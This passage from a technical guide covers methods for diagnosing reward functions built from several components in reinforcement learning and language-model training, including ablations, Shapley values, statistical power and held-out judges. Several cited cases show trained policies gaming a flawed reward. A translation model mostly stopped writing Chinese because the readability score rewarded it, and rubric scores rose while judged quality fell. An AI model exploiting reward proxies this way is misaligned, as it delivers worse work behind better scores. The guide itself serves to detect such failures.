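The influence measure applies only near the chosen action. Suppose an action is a single number a, and two components predict −(a − 1)² and −9a². The first is highest at a = 1, the second at a = 0, and their sum at a = 0.1. At a = 0.1 their slopes are 1.8 and −1.8, so each has half the influence, although the action is much closer to what the second component favours. The predictions also assume the current policy, so they cannot show how an agent would behave after retraining with other weights.

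Learning to predict each reward component separately is harder than learning to predict their total. In eight control tasks, a simple version of SAC-D performed worse than the ordinary algorithm, and MacGlashan and colleagues had to change how it trained its predictions before it matched the ordinary algorithm's performance.

A related measure, the reward difference explanation, compares two actions by subtracting one's predicted value from the other's for each reward component (*Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation*, 2024). *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies it to the video game Gopher, where an agent chose to move left without firing. Compared with moving left and firing, this action's predicted value was 0.396 higher on the gopher component and 0.047 lower on the ground component, so the gopher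 component accounts for the choice.

Later work extends these tools:

- *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also divides each component's prediction by the time at which the agent expects the reward.
- *Strategy Masking* (2025) gives each component's prediction an adjustable coefficient, so a designer can switch a component off in the agent's decisions.
- *TalkToAgent* (2025) has a language model rewrite a reward function's code so that it returns the components separately. A designer who uses this should check that the parts still add up to the original reward.

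For models trained with GRPO, which has no Q-function, the correlation with the advantage is the nearest substitute.

### Retrain without one component

The most direct test is to leave a component out, train again and compare the results. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) reports this test for each of five reward components used to train a 4-billion-parameter model to use tools. Removing the component for tool names lowered the score on one benchmark by 6.0 points and on another by 2.4. Removing the component for the quality of tool arguments lowered the score on a third benchmark by 4.2 points but raised it on the first, because the model made tool calls more aggressively. If the researchers had used only the first benchmark, they could have concluded that this component was harmful.

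Small tests often find no difference. *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping for Large Language Models* (2026) removes components from a reward that guides a model's self-correction rather than its training. On 100 reasoning questions, accuracy was 73% with the full reward and between 71% and 75% with one component removed. The paper concludes that no component is individually essential, but the margin of error was almost 9 points. A test would need about 7,900 questions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 73% to 71%, if the two versions answered different questions.

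Training runs also differ by chance. In their first three pairs of Connect Four runs, Luan and colleagues found that adding the language model's scores lowered one system's win rate by 5.6 percentage points on average. The whole drop came from one pair. In seven more pairs, the win rate rose in two, fell in two and tied in three, with changes ranging from −17.2 to +16.7 points. Playing more evaluation games with the same trained models would not have revealed this variation, so a removal test needs several training runs for each version.

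#### When overlapping components hide each other

If two components encourage the same behaviour, each can seem useless when it is removed on its own. For example, a word limit and a penalty for repetition might each be enough to keep answers short, so answers would get longer only if both were removed.

*MeClear* (2026) proves a version of this for an AI agent's stored memories. If either of two memories is enough to cause the same harm, removing them one at a time gives each a score of zero. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar failure in dividing credit among a team of agents. If every agent has an identical copy, removing one agent has no effect because its copy takes over.

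Both works compare removal with the Shapley value, which averages what an item contributes over every order in which the items could be added. Each of the two memories receives half the blame. The AirPods assembly experiment provides enough data to calculate Shapley values for the components of a reward. The robot finished 60% of attempts with the final reward alone, 76% with the progress term added, 80% with the stage bonus added and 92% with both. The progress term raised the success rate by 16 points when added first and 12 when added second, an average of 14. The stage bonus raised it by 20 or 16, an average of 18. These averages add up to the full gain of 32 points, whereas the losses from removing each component separately add up to only 28.

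The full calculation requires a training run for every combination of components, which is 8 runs for three components and 1,024 for ten, before any repeats. Researchers can reduce the number of runs by using the correlations to find overlapping components and then removing each overlapping set together.

#### Reversing a component and changing the structure

If removing a component makes no difference, the policy may have ignored it or may have followed it without benefit. Luan and colleagues separated these possibilities in Connect Four by reversing the sign of a reward that used fixed rules to score each move. The reward for winning stayed the same throughout. The agent won 57.2% of its games with the reward for winning alone, 46.7% with the move scores added and 2.8% with those scores reversed. With the scores reversed, it won at most 3 of 60 games in each of the three training runs.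 The agent was therefore highly sensitive to the move scores, but adding them in their intended direction didn't help. Reversal is suitable only for harmless simulations, since reversing a safety penalty would train a policy to do damage.

Removing components one at a time also cannot test the rule that combines them, so Verma tested the components and the rule separately in the search-agent project. Of the changes to the reward's structure, replacing the adaptive gate with one of constant strength gave the worst result. Verma also marks which removal tests are unfinished and how strong a claim each test supports.

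### Evaluate with held-out criteria and judges shown no rubric

A component may guide the policy exactly as intended while the responses get worse. Detecting this requires an evaluation that the reward didn't shape.

The panel comparisons by Mahmoud and colleagues can help locate the fault in a reward. If stronger judges reject criteria that the training judge marked as met, the training judge is at fault. If they prefer the trained policy only when they see the rubric, the fault is in the rubric's criteria or how the reward combines them. In science, even the policy trained with the more accurate judge won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric.

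*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a similar comparison in which the judge reads each pair of answers in both orders. A win counts only if both verdicts agree, which guards against a bias toward the first answer. In medicine, the untrained model beat the policy trained on the weighted sum in 66% of decided pairs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, and in 94% with GPT-5.6-luna.

In science, where the two judges disagreed, separate questions helped to explain why. The researchers took the trained policy's answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had preferred and asked it only whether they avoided unhelpful and repeated material. At most 1% passed, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's answers. The preferred answers' completeness had apparently outweighed their length in the overall judgment. An overall preference can hide such a tradeoff, so the designer should also ask about the important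 qualities separately.

Outside evaluation can also show that a component is missing. Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate from English into Chinese, with rewards for accuracy and readability. After GRPO training, 68.7% of its outputs were not in Chinese, up from 14.7%, because the readability measure gave such text good scores. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, rated the trained model's translations above the original model's only 33.2% of the time. Adding a penalty for using the wrong language reduced the non-Chinese outputs to 1.2% and raised that rate to 71.5%.

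A lower score on one component doesn't always make the result worse overall. After GRPO training, the accuracy score of Sarashina, a Japanese model, fell from 0.66 to 0.62, but GPT-4o-mini still chose its translations 66% of the time. GPT-4o-mini also assessed readability and may have given it more weight than accuracy.

Held-out criteria lose their independence if a designer keeps using them to choose rewards or checkpoints. Luan and colleagues check whether earlier work has used the validation data and, if so, revise the data's status. A designer can keep one set of criteria for routine decisions and another for a single final evaluation.

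### Symptoms, causes and tests

| Symptom | Likely causes | Test that distinguishes them |
|---|---|---|
| A component's average doesn't improve | Its scores never reach the update, all responses tie, or other components outweigh it | Log the scores used in the update and their spread within groups, then correlate the component with the advantage |
| Total reward rises while correctness falls | Easier components dominate, or they conflict with correctness | Compare the correlation between correctness and the advantage before and after normalising each component |
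| A component gets worse despite a positive correlation with the advantage | It has a negative net weight and overlaps with a favoured component | Regress the advantage on all the components together |
| Removing any one component changes nothing | The components overlap, the test is too small, or the policy ignores them | Remove overlapping components together, add test questions and training runs, and reverse a component in a harmless simulation |
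| A removal helps in one training run and hurts in another | Chance differences between runs, or an unstable training method | Repeat both versions with several matched seeds |
| The rubric score rises but held-out quality doesn't | The judge makes errors, the rubric omits something, or easy criteria make up for critical ones | Apply the same rubric with a stronger judge, compare responses without a rubric, and edit responses to see what earns points |
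| Two outside judges disagree about the trained policy | They value completeness and brevity differently, or one is unreliable | Ask about each quality separately, and check both judges against human experts |
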